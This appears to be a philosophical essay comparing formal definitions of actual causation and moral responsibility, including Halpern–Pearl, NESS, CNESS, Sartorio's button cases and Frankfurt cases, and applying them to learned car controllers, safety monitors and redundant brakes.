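The older versions allowed W to take values it did not actually have. The collision would depend on L if we supposed that the monitor's alarm had been off, but it would equally depend on A if we supposed that L had been 0. To exclude the alarm as a cause, Halpern and Pearl added the requirement that, with A at 1 and L at 0, the collision must still happen when any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Resetting MB to 0 prevents the collision, so the alarm doesn't count as a cause. The modified definition doesn't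 need this requirement because it keeps W at its actual values.

An engineer could apply the modified definition by rerunning the scene in a simulator with other parameters while keeping the monitor's brakes off, as they were in the crash.

Halpern also proves that if an outcome depends on a single variable's value in the ordinary way, that value is a cause of the outcome under all three versions of his definition. So θ = 12 m was a cause of the collision with the barrier, and whenever the parameter test gives yes, the definition does too. But the definition is narrower than influence. Under it, θ did not cause "a collision" when the barrier fell 10 m in front of the car, whichever other variables one holds fixed.

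### Wright's NESS test

The test that Porter and colleagues suggest for causal responsibility is the legal scholar Richard Wright's. Its name, NESS, stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and it does not ask what would have happened otherwise. Wright is sceptical of attempts to define causation with structural equations, but Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that they can express his test, in three steps:

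1. A set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation for that result gives it whatever the variables outside the set may be.
2. A condition is a direct cause of a result if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result, and the set would not be sufficient without it.
3. A condition is a cause of a result if a chain of direct causes leads from one to the other.

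L = 1 is sufficient for LB = 1, and LB = 1 is sufficient for C = 1. Neither result follows from an empty set of conditions, so each condition is a direct cause of the next, and the controller's command caused the collision. It doesn't matter that the monitor would have stepped in, because the test uses only conditions that actually held.

The alarm causes nothing in the model. It feeds only into MB, which was 0 because LB was 1, and LB = 1 was sufficient for MB = 0 with or without the alarm.

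The NESS test gives the wrong result if we change the scene so that the controller keeps driving and the monitor brakes. Now L = 0, so LB = 0. LB = 0 and A = 1 are together sufficient for MB = 1, and A = 1 alone is not, so LB = 0 is a direct cause of MB = 1. MB = 1 is a direct cause of the collision. By the test, then, the controller caused the collision by not braking for an obstacle that did not exist, and an investigator who relied on it would blame the controller for a correct decision. Beckers calls the equivalent result in another example unacceptable.

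Halpern (2008) put the test into equations before Beckers did. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* gives a definition motivated by the test, along with conditions under which it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition. Beckers objects that the 2008 definition misses some plain cases of dependence. In one, a trainee assassin loses his nerve and his supervisor shoots the victim instead. The death depends on the supervisor's shot, but the shot is not a cause under Halpern's 2008 definition.

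### Adding a difference

In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens (2015) require causation to be asymmetric, meaning that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused the same outcome. Beckers shows that their definition amounts to counting X = x as a cause if it passes the NESS test and some other value x′ would not have passed it for the same outcome.

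The controller's command does not count as a cause under this definition. L = 1 passes the NESS test, but so does L = 0, through the monitor, and L has no other values. LB fails for the same reason, and A and MB do not pass the NESS test. Under this definition, therefore, nothing in the model caused the collision.

To deal with such cases, Beckers and Vennekens added times in their later paper. The car example can then be modeled so that both brake commands reach the brakes, the controller's at 0 s and the monitor's at 0.2 s, and the car brakes if either arrives. The monitor's command arrives after the car has begun to brake, so it cannot have produced the braking. The monitor's command also no longer depends on what the controller does, so the absence of the controller's command would not have produced anything. The controller's command therefore counts as a cause.

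Timing doesn't help if the monitor acts only after it finds that the controller has not braked. For backups of that kind, Beckers and Vennekens ask whether the backup might have failed. In one of their examples, a fielder catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people deny that the catch saved the window, presumably because the wall was certain to stop the ball. If the backup had been a boy with a rock, he might well have missed. So whether the controller caused the collision could depend on how reliable the monitor was, even though the monitor never acted. It is odd for causation to depend on that, though people may judge it that way.

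Beckers changed the added condition instead. Under his Counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition, X = x is a cause if it passes the NESS test along some path of variables, and some other value x′ would not have passed it along that path or any part of it. L = 1 leads to the collision through LB alone. L = 0 leads to it only through LB and then MB, and MB is not on the path from L = 1, so the command is a cause.

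The definition also removes the strange result about the controller that keeps driving. L = 0 leads to the collision through LB and MB, but L = 1 would have led to it through LB, which is part of that path, so the decision not to brake does not count as a cause.

| Definition | Controller's command (L = 1) | Monitor's alarm (A = 1) | Controller not braking, in the changed scene (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
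| Dependence | no | no | no |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | no | no |
| NESS | cause | no | cause |
| Beckers–Vennekens, without times | no | no | no |
| CNESS | cause | no | no |

Lee and Bareinboim use the standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. It has the same equations as the case here. For the last three definitions they share with the table (Halpern–Pearl, Beckers–Vennekens and CNESS), their verdicts match those in the table on the command.

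### Disagreements that remain

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition and CNESS agree on the false alarm but disagree on other cases. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) adapts an example from Halpern and Pearl in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. In the adapted version, C shoots only because B does not. The prisoner would have survived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, but changing only one of these would not have saved him. Loading the gun is therefore part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, even though nobody fired it. Under CNESS it is not a cause, which seems right.

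The results also depend on the choice of variables. If an investigator leaves out LB and MB and writes only C = L or A, the controller and the monitor have identical roles. The alarm alone is sufficient for the collision, so it passes the NESS test, and on the modified Halpern–Pearl definition L and A are jointly a cause. LB and MB represent which program actually applied the brakes. A car's brake log might record this, but which variables an investigator should include within a neural network is much less clear.

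Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, are more critical of the usual method of proposing a definition that fits the known examples and repairing it when it fails on a new one. They see little reason to trust such a definition beyond those examples, particularly where variables take more than two values. Their account considers all the alternative states of a network at once and assigns a strength to each causal link. It covers direct causes between one time step and the next, but a collision can result from a second or more of a controller's outputs.

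None of this undermines the verdict on the false alarm. The controller's command is a cause under three of the definitions. None of them makes the alarm a cause, and the exception required only that the times agree.

### How much responsibility?

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), also works with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition if the count N includes the variables that must be held fixed. The collision depends on the controller's command only if MB is held at 0, so N is 1 and the controller's degree of responsibility is ½. The monitor's is 0 because its alarm is not part of any cause of the collision.

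Agents' scores need not add up to 1, so the controller's score of ½ is not a share of responsibility, and no other agent has the remaining half. The score also depends on more than what the controller did. The same braking would score 1 without the monitor. With a second faulty monitor backing up the first, it would score ⅓, because one would have to hold two variables fixed. A manufacturer could therefore lower its controller's score by adding backups that share the controller's fault.

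The score also does not depend on how bad the collision was or what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, blame, that depends on what the agent believed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adds that the score uses only one cause, although an agent may have taken part in many, and that the number of causes is some evidence of the agent's power over the outcome.

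A purely counterfactual score has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't distinguish having a fault from having caused the crash. If the false alarm is treated as the monitor's action, Mu and Najib's method gives the controller and the monitor ½ each, because either program alone was enough to guarantee the crash. The monitor would then be as responsible as the controller for the collision, even though the monitor never braked. The monitor may be just as defective, and the manufacturer should repair both, but that doesn't mean the monitor caused this crash.

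### Jones and Black

Jiang and Naumov start from the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt argued against this principle with a case that resembles the false alarm. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but would rather not interfere. He will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Because of Black, Jones could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt argued that Jones is still responsible, since Black contributed nothing to what Jones did.

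In place of the principle, Frankfurt suggested that people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. Black was not the reason Jones acted, and the monitor was not the reason the controller braked. If Frankfurt is right, the controller can be responsible even though the crash would have happened anyway. Under Jiang and Naumov's strategic definition, it would not be responsible, because nothing it could have done would have kept the lorry from hitting the car.

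Robert Kane and David Widerker gave what became the main reply, asking how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the decision was already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered in 1998 with a case in which the backup needs no sign. It runs alongside the person's own thinking and takes effect only if the person does not reach the same decision independently.

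The reply is weaker against the false alarm. The monitor does not rely on any sign of what the controller will do, because it acts 0.2 s later if the car is not already braking. The controller also had an alternative, in the sense that the brakes could have stayed off, and only the collision was unavoidable. Even so, someone who thinks determinism excludes moral responsibility will say that a controller whose parameters and observations fix its output could never be morally responsible, with or without a monitor.

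Frankfurt's argument, if it works, removes an objection to holding the controller responsible but gives no positive reason to do so. Jones is responsible partly because he acted for reasons of his own, and a parallel with Jones does not show that a braking policy has reasons of its own.

### Causing a crash without being responsible for it

Most people who require causation do not think it is enough. Beckers sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome:

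1. The agent had control over the action.
2. The action caused the outcome, in the CNESS sense.
3. The agent believed that another action was available that would have made the outcome less likely, or that would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Beckers treats the first condition as met whenever the action results from the system's program running correctly. Porter and colleagues would object that this isn't the ability to choose otherwise. Beckers accepts that philosophers disagree about control and adopts the simpler reading for current AI systems.

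The second part of the belief condition covers outcomes that would happen anyway. Suppose every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. No one's shot makes the death more likely, so if only the probability of the death mattered, nobody would be responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Each member could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely, and is responsible for not doing so.

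The two probabilities can change in opposite directions, and when they do, the probability of the outcome takes priority. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin flips a switch that raises the probability that a bomb will explode from 0.6 to 1. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch also lowers the probability that he will cause the explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. It would be perverse to excuse him because he became less likely to cause it.

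If the controller somehow had accurate beliefs about the lorry and the monitor, it would meet the belief condition, because it would believe that a collision was certain whether it braked or not, but that it would cause the collision only by braking. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α is the weight given to the second increase. For this controller, the degree is 0 + α × 1 = α. If it had thought the monitor would brake with a probability of only 0.7, the degree would be 0.3 + α. Unlike the score of ½, this measure depends on what the agent believed as well as on what happened.

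The actual controller had no such beliefs. Its sensor reported an obstacle, and nothing in the example suggests that the controller represented the lorry or assigned probabilities to anything. On Beckers's definition, it caused the collision but was not responsible for it. The belief condition fits the engineers better, because they could have known that the two programs shared a sensor and that needless braking is dangerous in traffic. Their decisions would also need to meet the causal condition, and the collision did depend on any decision that left the sensor faulty.

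### Comparing the definitions in a card game

The examples so far involve one or two actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues asked how the definitions perform when several agents act in turn, each with only partial information. They begin with an assassin who has two chances to poison a glass of water and will use the second only if the water is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. This example has the same structure as the false alarm, with the assassin acting as his own backup.

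The death does not depend on any single action of his, but it does depend on two together. If he had not poisoned the water at the first chance and had still left it alone at the second, the victim would have lived. So if the but-for test allows sets of actions to be causes, leaving the water alone at the second chance becomes part of the cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this, because he left the water alone only after seeing that it was already poisoned. They propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. Otherwise, the action should be held fixed.

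They also require the cause and the things held fixed to include as few things as possible in total. This requirement addresses a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water and an assassin, who sees this, poisons the wine. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the death depends on the assassin's choice without anything being held fixed. That choice alone is the smaller set, so the requirement excludes the bodyguard's choice as a cause.

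Triantafyllou and colleagues say that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Lack of control can't be the whole explanation, because the controller in the false alarm had none either, yet its command is a cause under their definition. The difference is that the bodyguard's choice adds nothing to an already complete cause, whereas the collision has no complete cause without the controller's command.

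Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition also changes the degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's score gives the assassin ½ because he would have tried again, and would give him 1 if he had planned only one attempt. But an assassin should not be less responsible because he is more determined. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own backup actions out of N, so the assassin scores 1 in both cases. The false-alarm controller still scores ½ because its backup was another program.

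To see how often these differences matter, the researchers simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid cards for prizes. One team followed fixed rules, and the other chose partly at random. For each of five deck sizes, they took 50 games that the rule-following team had failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure. Even a simple 0–0 draw with five cards had 19 combinations of causes and things held fixed.

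With six cards, the two players took 12 actions in a game. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, two or more of these actions were part of a cause in at least half of the games even though the player would have had different information in the alternative scenario. Under the but-for test, this was true of three or more actions. At least half of the games also had four or more Halpern–Pearl causes that were larger than necessary, counting what must be held fixed, out of a typical total of about 13. Correcting such results changed the two players' scores, and the largest combined change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

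The errors count as errors only under two requirements that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, and their own definition meets both by design. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of definition often changes who is responsible and how much, but not that their definition is correct. The players' rules were also hand-written, and the researchers knew both the rules and every random draw, which an investigator of a real crash would rarely know.

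The search is another obstacle. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried every combination of up to four alternative actions, which is feasible for a short card game. Lee and Bareinboim's newer definition, which also aims to handle switches, comes with an algorithm for the search. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of variables if each variable has few inputs and the causal paths are short. They ran it on random models with up to 20 variables. A model of even a one-minute drive by Kieto's network would need a variable for every action, and so far more than 20.

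## The view that responsibility does not require causation: the button cases

In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Carolina Sartorio (2004) argues that people can be morally responsible for an outcome even if nothing they did or failed to do caused it. She assumes that omissions can be causes. If they never were, as Michael Moore holds, her claim would be easy to show, because people are plainly responsible for some harms they fail to prevent.

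She argues against a principle she calls Moral Entails Causal: if an agent is responsible for an outcome, it is because one of the agent's actions or omissions caused it. An outcome here is something in the outside world, such as a death or a fire. Without that restriction, the principle would lead to a regress. To be responsible for something, people would have to have caused it and be responsible for its cause, which they would also have to have caused, and so on without end.

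The principle that being responsible for an outcome requires causing it is plausible. Suppose a man and a sniper fire at the man's enemy at the same moment, and only the sniper's bullet hits. The man is responsible for trying to kill his enemy but not for the death, apparently because his shot didn't cause it. An engineer who clears a controller by showing that another component caused the crash relies on the same principle.

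### Two Buttons and Stuck Button

In the case called Two Buttons, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless someone seals the room. Sealing it requires pressing two buttons, A and B, at the same moment, two seconds from now. Worker A sits beside button A, and worker B sits beside button B in another room. Preventing accidents is their job and both know what to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

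In the variant, Stuck Button, nobody sits beside button B. A safety mechanism is set to press it at the right moment, but the button sticks. Worker A, who doesn't know this, keeps reading, and the chemical explodes.

Sartorio's argument has six steps:

1. Worker A is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Worker A's failure to press did not cause the explosion in Stuck Button.
3. If it did not cause the explosion in Stuck Button, it did not cause it in Two Buttons.
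4. So it did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons.
5. Nothing else that worker A did or failed to do caused the explosion in Two Buttons.
6. So Moral Entails Causal is false.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, and Sartorio takes step 5 to be clearly true. She argues for the first three.

### A colleague's failure as an excuse

Two Buttons has the same form as the river example in which two factories each dump 20 kg of pollutant. Neither worker could have prevented the explosion, given what the other did, so neither is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's strategic definition.

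Sartorio thinks this is wrong because of what it implies about moral luck. She uses the term here for cases in which someone acts badly but is not responsible for a harm because circumstances outside their control intervened. If a gust of wind deflects a gunman's bullet and lightning kills his target at the same moment, the gunman is not responsible for the death. In Two Buttons, each worker's luck would have to be the other's failure to press. The workers would then excuse each other, although the explosion happened only because both did wrong. Sartorio concludes that they share responsibility, as members of a gang share responsibility for a robbery.

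In her view, a stuck button is different because a mechanical failure can excuse someone. She compares Stuck Button to a case from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a man on a beach ignores a drowning child. Unknown to him, sharks would have attacked him before he could reach the child. He is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for the death.

The six steps require only that worker A is responsible in Two Buttons, so they don't depend on this contrast. Sartorio points out that someone who rejects moral luck could hold worker A responsible in both cases. She reads Derek Parfit as denying that it could matter morally whether the other party is a person or a mechanism. The contrast does matter for her replacement principle and for learned controllers.

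### Too many causes

Pressing button A in Stuck Button would not have prevented the explosion. To count worker A's failure as a cause, one would have to say that pressing A would have prevented the explosion if button B had also been working. Sartorio argues that this reasoning would count far too many omissions as causes. On this reasoning, a doctor who doesn't operate on an inoperable brain tumour would cause the patient's death, even if the doctor knew that surgery was useless, because the patient would have lived if the doctor had operated and the tumour had been less deep. The man on the beach would cause the drowning even if sharks, strong currents and a concrete wall all lay between him and the child.

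In her most extreme example, a woman in Wisconsin doesn't carry an umbrella to work, and the next day her friend's plant dies in Argentina. A man named Larry might have been disposed to fly to Argentina and water the plant if the woman carried an umbrella. He wasn't, but if he had been, and she had carried one, the plant would have lived. By the same reasoning, the woman's not carrying an umbrella caused the plant's death. This is worse than the familiar complaint that if a friend's failure to water a plant killed it, so did the Queen of England's, because the Queen's failure at least has something to do with watering.

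The severity of the problem depends on which variables the model contains. On the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the missing umbrella and Larry's missing disposition are jointly a cause of the plant's death if the model has a variable for each. If the model treats Larry's disposition as fixed, the missing umbrella is not a cause of the death. Someone who wants to count worker A's failure as a cause therefore needs a reason for letting button B vary while keeping Larry's disposition fixed.

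### The person in the other room

Two Buttons and Stuck Button differ only in why button B stayed up. Sartorio argues that this difference can't affect what worker A caused. When two rocks shatter a window together, the causal role of one rock depends on whether and how the other hit the window, not on whether a person or an automatic catapult threw it.

She adds that the main theories of causation treat the two cases alike. On a simple regularity theory, a cause is something sufficient for its effect in the circumstances. Worker A's failure was sufficient for the explosion in both cases, so it was a cause in both. On a simple counterfactual theory, worker A's failure was not a cause in either case, because the explosion would have happened without it.

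If this is right, each failure in Two Buttons prevented the other from causing the explosion. Either failure would have caused it if the other worker had pressed. Sartorio calls this causal luck, and she holds that it can occur without moral luck.

### Responsibility through a shared failure

The buttons surely had something to do with the explosion, so if neither worker's individual failure caused it, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio proposes that the cause was the workers' joint failure to press both buttons. This failure occurs whenever at least one worker fails to press, and in the circumstances the explosion happens in exactly those cases.

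She compares it with a case in which Jim thinks a concertgoer is rude for not clapping. Jim would have thought the same if the concertgoer had moved only the left hand or only the right. The failure to clap, which means the failure to move both hands, caused his opinion.

Worker A's failure guarantees the shared failure, which causes the explosion, but A's failure doesn't itself cause the explosion. This may seem odd, but Sartorio gives a parallel. Suzy cries when she learns that her grandfather is mortal. She doesn't know that he has just died. His death entails that he was mortal, and she cried because he was mortal, but his death didn't make her cry.

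Sartorio proposes replacing Moral Entails Causal with the principle that if an agent is responsible for an outcome, it is because the agent is responsible for something that caused the outcome. Sartorio's dissertation, *The Causal and the Moral* (2003), contains an earlier version of the argument and describes causation as necessary for transmitting responsibility but not for its existence. Under the new principle, the man who fired alongside the sniper is still not responsible for the death, since he was responsible for nothing that caused it.

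The view also applies to larger groups. In an election with 100 potential voters, Bad gets 30 votes and Good gets 20, and the other 50 people, who all prefer Good, stay at home. One more vote would not have changed the result, so on Sartorio's view no single abstention caused Bad's victory. But Good would have won with 11 more votes. She suggests that the lack of those votes caused the result, and that each abstainer may be responsible for the result by sharing responsibility for that lack.

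The weak point in Sartorio's argument is the claim that worker A is responsible for the shared failure in Two Buttons but not in Stuck Button. A's own failure guarantees the shared failure in both cases, so guaranteeing it can't be enough to make A responsible. Sartorio points out that the shared failure in Two Buttons depended only on two people's wrongdoing, whereas in Stuck Button a machine was involved. She says that explaining exactly why this matters would require a fuller account of moral luck. Her principle therefore traces the moral difference between the cases to the shared failure without explaining that difference.

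### Denying that the workers are responsible

Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, rejects step 1. He holds that when each of two people's omissions is enough to let a harm happen, neither person is responsible for it. This follows because he bases responsibility for omissions on counterfactual dependence, and the explosion did not depend on either worker's failure alone. He allows that people can be responsible for a harm when each person's action is enough to cause it. Sartorio argues that the same is true of omissions in *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (2012), one of the articles Moore was answering.

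Moore describes his reply as trading intuitions about related cases, and such an exchange is unlikely to settle the matter. He can still blame each worker for ignoring the leak, but on his view each escapes responsibility for the explosion because a colleague was equally careless, which is hard to accept.

Legal theorists disagree about related cases. Suppose a garage neglects to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then doesn't press the pedal. Richard Wright, who devised the NESS test, thinks one such omission can preempt the other. According to Moore, most legal theorists, himself included, find Wright's intuitions about these cases unintelligible. Preemption would be even harder to find in Two Buttons, because the two failures are simultaneous and neither affects the other.

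### Counting each failure as a cause

One can also accept that the workers are responsible and insist that each failure was a cause. Petersson (2013), in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement*, argues that people who drop the causal requirement because of such cases oversimplify the relation between causation and counterfactual dependence, since an act can be causally involved in a harm without making a marginal difference to it. He also argues that without the requirement we could not say who shares responsibility for harms such as over-farming, where the people involved may have no organisation or common intention.

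Sartorio's principle partly answers this, because it requires the shared failure itself to be a cause. But she still has to say whose failures are part of it. Job descriptions pick out two people in the plant, but on a road we again face the problem of the passer-by who could have dragged the barrier away.

If each worker's failure caused the explosion in Two Buttons because it was sufficient, then worker A's failure caused the explosion in Stuck Button too. Worker A would then meet all of Beckers's conditions for responsibility in both cases, because each time she believed that pressing would make an explosion less likely. This position is consistent, but it also makes the man on the beach responsible for a death he could not have prevented, because the sharks would have stopped him.

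### Serious possibilities

Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, tries to keep both the causal requirement and the contrast between the cases by rejecting step 3. On her view, whether a causal claim is true depends on the context, which helps to determine the right model of the situation. Suppose a patient needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and receives exactly 100 mg. That dose saved the patient if the hospital would normally have given none, but not if it would normally have given 200 mg.

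Whittle models Two Buttons with a variable for each button and an equation on which the explosion happens unless both buttons go down. The explosion doesn't depend on worker A while button B is up. But setting button B alone to "down" would not change the outcome, so Whittle allows the modeller to do that, and the explosion then depends on worker A. Worker A's failure to press the button is therefore a cause, and so is worker B's, by the same reasoning.

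The same equations fit Stuck Button and would give the same result, but Whittle argues that the jam belongs in the fixed background, like the oxygen in the air. With button B fixed in the up position, nothing worker A could do would change the outcome, so her failure was not a cause. Whittle treats the cases differently because a model should represent only serious possibilities. Worker B could easily have had a change of mind, but a jammed button is likely to stay jammed until a mechanic repairs it.

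Halpern shares Whittle's view that there must be more to causality than the structural equations. He argued for it in 2008 and combined the equations with a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. Whittle also cites 2009 experiments by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in which people were much more likely to call an event a cause if it violated a norm. These experiments did not concern joint failures. To test the contrast directly, researchers would have to ask people about worker A in both versions, with a careless colleague and with a jammed button, and see whether their causal judgements changed along with their moral ones.

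Whittle argues that the contrast depends on how likely the obstacle was to defeat the rescue, not on whether people or machines were involved. If only one old, well-fed shark had been near the beach, with a slim chance of attacking, the man would be responsible for the child's death even though the obstacle was natural. In another of her variants, the automatic button is jammed but had a 30% chance of working. If that chance lasted until the explosion, pressing A would have lowered the probability of an explosion from 1 to 0.7, so worker A's failure to press it made a difference. If the button was definitely jammed at some moment before the explosion, the failure arguably made no difference.

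Likelihood can't be the whole explanation. Whittle also considers a worker B so lazy that there was no chance of her pressing. Whittle still counts both failures as causes, because worker B's duty to press outweighs the improbability. But the safety mechanism was supposed to press too, and Whittle includes the proper functioning of a system among the norms that can guide a model. If a duty can make an impossible press a serious possibility, it isn't clear why a function can't. Stuck Button should therefore get the same treatment as the case of the lazy worker, unless duties count for more than functions. In that case, the explanation again depends on a difference between people and machines.

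Worker A's knowledge creates another difficulty. Whittle says that if worker A knew for certain that worker B would never press the button, her own failure to press would not be a cause. Sartorio holds that what people know is irrelevant to what their omissions cause. It seems simpler to say that the knowledge gives worker A an excuse but does not change the causes.

### Disjunctive causes

In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2023) defends a version of her earlier account with new examples. In one, a capable swimmer, Lazy, decides not to rescue a drowning child. At the same time Sharky, who doesn't know about Lazy, releases sharks into the water to prevent any rescue. The child drowns. Sartorio argues that Lazy's failure didn't cause the death, because there were sharks in the water, and how they got there can't make a causal difference. Releasing the sharks didn't cause it either, she argues, because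 nobody attempted a rescue. Yet somebody is clearly to blame, and she finds it plausible that both are.

She proposes that the child died because either Lazy didn't attempt a rescue or Sharky released the sharks. This "either–or" fact is a disjunctive cause. The death depended on it, since the child would have lived if neither part had been true. She argues that the fact that both parts were true could not be the cause, because a combination can contribute something only if at least one of its parts does. A disjunction is not made up of its alternatives in that way.

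Once disjunctive causes are allowed, it is easy to generate more of them. When Suzy's rock breaks a window just before Billy's arrives, the breaking depends on the fact that either Suzy or Billy threw, but not on Suzy's throw alone. If that made the disjunction the cause, Suzy's throw would not be the cause, although she is to blame. Stephen Yablo avoids this by excluding highly disjunctive events as causes. Sartorio objects that this would also exclude omissions, since failing to rescue a child amounts to doing any one of the many other things a person could have been doing.

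Sartorio limits disjunctive causes to cases where no individual process explains the outcome. A physical process ran from Suzy's throw to the window, so no disjunctive cause is needed there. For a single omission, the process can be one that would have occurred, such as a rescue that would have succeeded. Lazy could not have started such a process on his own, because Sharky would also have had to act differently. The restriction is sensible, but applying it requires already knowing when an individual explanation is good enough, and she leaves that to a theory of causation or explanation.

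She also says that the disjunctive fact need not be a cause in a strict sense if it helps to explain the outcome in a way that matters for responsibility. This makes her view easier to accept but brings it closer to the views of some defenders of causation. Petersson, for example, says that when we hold people to account for an event, we assume that their actions and intentions help explain why it occurred.

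Judgements about these cases are not very stable. In *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst*, Talbert replies to Sartorio on a related puzzle about a thirsty traveller and stresses that changing the details can change our intuitions. He largely agrees with her about what caused what, but is less sure of her conclusions.

### Two learned brakes

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s has two brakes, each with its own learned controller and each able to slow the car at 3.75 m/s². The controllers come from separate training runs, have separate parameters and receive no information about each other. A barrier stands 16 m ahead, and neither brake fires. The possible results are:

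- with neither brake, the car hits the barrier at 15 m/s
- with one brake, it hits at √(15² − 2 × 3.75 × 16) = √105, about 10.2 m/s
- with both brakes, it stops in 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m, one metre short of the barrier

Let B₁ and B₂ each be 1 if the corresponding brake fires, and let C be 1 if the car hits the barrier. Each is 0 otherwise. C is 0 only if B₁ and B₂ are both 1. In the actual crash, B₁ and B₂ are both 0, and changing either one alone leaves C at 1, so the collision depends on neither brake by itself. The answer to the parameter test is no for each controller's parameters separately and yes for the two sets together. The impact speed does depend on each brake, since either would have reduced it by about 4.8 m/s.

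On the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, B₁ = 0 is not a cause of the collision by itself, because the car still crashes if B₁ is changed while B₂ is held at its actual value of 0. B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0 together are a cause, since changing both prevents the collision but changing only one doesn't. Each failure is therefore part of a cause, and Halpern proves that any part of a cause on the modified definition is a cause by itself on the two older definitions. For the outcome "an impact at 15 m/s", each failure is a cause on all three definitions.

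According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Halpern suggests reading "part of a cause" as "cause" under the modified definition. Each brake's failure would then have caused the collision, contrary to step 4 of Sartorio's argument. But the paper also notes that this reading makes every vote a cause in an example where Halpern expected only two causes.

Under Beckers's CNESS definition, whether the first brake's failure caused the collision depends on which variables the model includes, so an investigator could change the verdict by adding the impact speed. In a model with only B₁, B₂ and C, the failure is sufficient for the collision, and the brake's firing would have contributed nothing to it, so the failure is a cause. If the model also includes the impact speed, there is a path under the NESS test from the failure to the collision through a speed of 15 m/s. But the brake's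 firing would have led to the collision along the same path, through a speed of 10.2 m/s, so the failure is not a cause.

The explosion in the plant either happens or doesn't, but a crash can be more or less severe, so Sartorio's principle is needed less often for crashes. If a passenger died at 15 m/s but would have survived at 10.2 m/s, the death depended on each brake separately, and each failure passes an ordinary but-for test. If the passenger would have died at either speed, the death has the same structure as the explosion in Two Buttons, because neither brake alone would have prevented it.

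The result also depends on the two controllers having different parameters. If both brakes ran copies of one network, and "different parameters" meant changing the code in every copy, a single change could make both brakes fire. The collision would then depend on that code, even though the brakes behaved exactly as before.

Suppose instead that two suppliers each released a brake without adequate testing. Each can truthfully say that its own brake would not have prevented the collision even if it had fired, because the other supplier's brake didn't fire. Sartorio's argument against letting two wrongs excuse each other applies directly to the suppliers, but less clearly to the brakes, because it concerns wrongdoing by moral agents.

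### A learned controller at the second button

This case applies Sartorio's contrast to a learned controller, which her examples don't include. Worker A is beside button A at the plant, and the controller operates button B. The controller receives the leak sensor's signal, and its parameters turn that signal into a decision not to press, although button B works. Worker A keeps reading instead of pressing button A, and the chemical explodes. Either the controller resembles the stuck mechanism and worker A is excused, or it resembles worker B and worker A shares the blame.

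The controller's parameters and the sensor reading fixed what it would do, but Sartorio's argument doesn't support likening it to the stuck mechanism for that reason. She says that worker A would still be responsible if the person in the other room had been completely determined to do the wrong thing. The parameter test doesn't distinguish the controller from the stuck mechanism, because the controller would have pressed with different parameters and the stuck button would also have gone down if someone had built it differently.

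Sartorio's test is whether the other party is a moral agent who behaved unacceptably. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system has no moral duties and can't choose to act otherwise, the controller is not such an agent. Considered by itself, it should then be treated like the stuck button, even though it selected an action and the button didn't.

On Whittle's approach, the result depends on the type of controller. If the controller chose partly at random and kept a 30% chance of pressing until the last moment, worker A could have lowered the probability of an explosion, so her failure to press counts as a cause. If the controller always gives the same output for the same reading, she could not have lowered it. Whittle could still treat the controller's pressing as a serious possibility because it was supposed to press, but that would again give functions the weight Whittle gives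 to duties.

People may also have contributed to the controller's failure. Suppose its engineers knew such leaks could happen but never trained it on readings like this one. The explosion then depended on both worker A's carelessness and the engineers', much as the drowning depended on both Lazy and Sharky. The sharks were not moral agents, but Sartorio did not excuse Lazy, because a blameworthy person had put them there. Sharky meant to cause harm and the engineers did not, but this difference seems unimportant, because the workers in Two Buttons did not mean to cause harm either. Worker A would share responsibility with the engineers, whether or not the controller can be blamed. Worker A would likewise share responsibility with a technician whose neglect had made an ordinary button stick.

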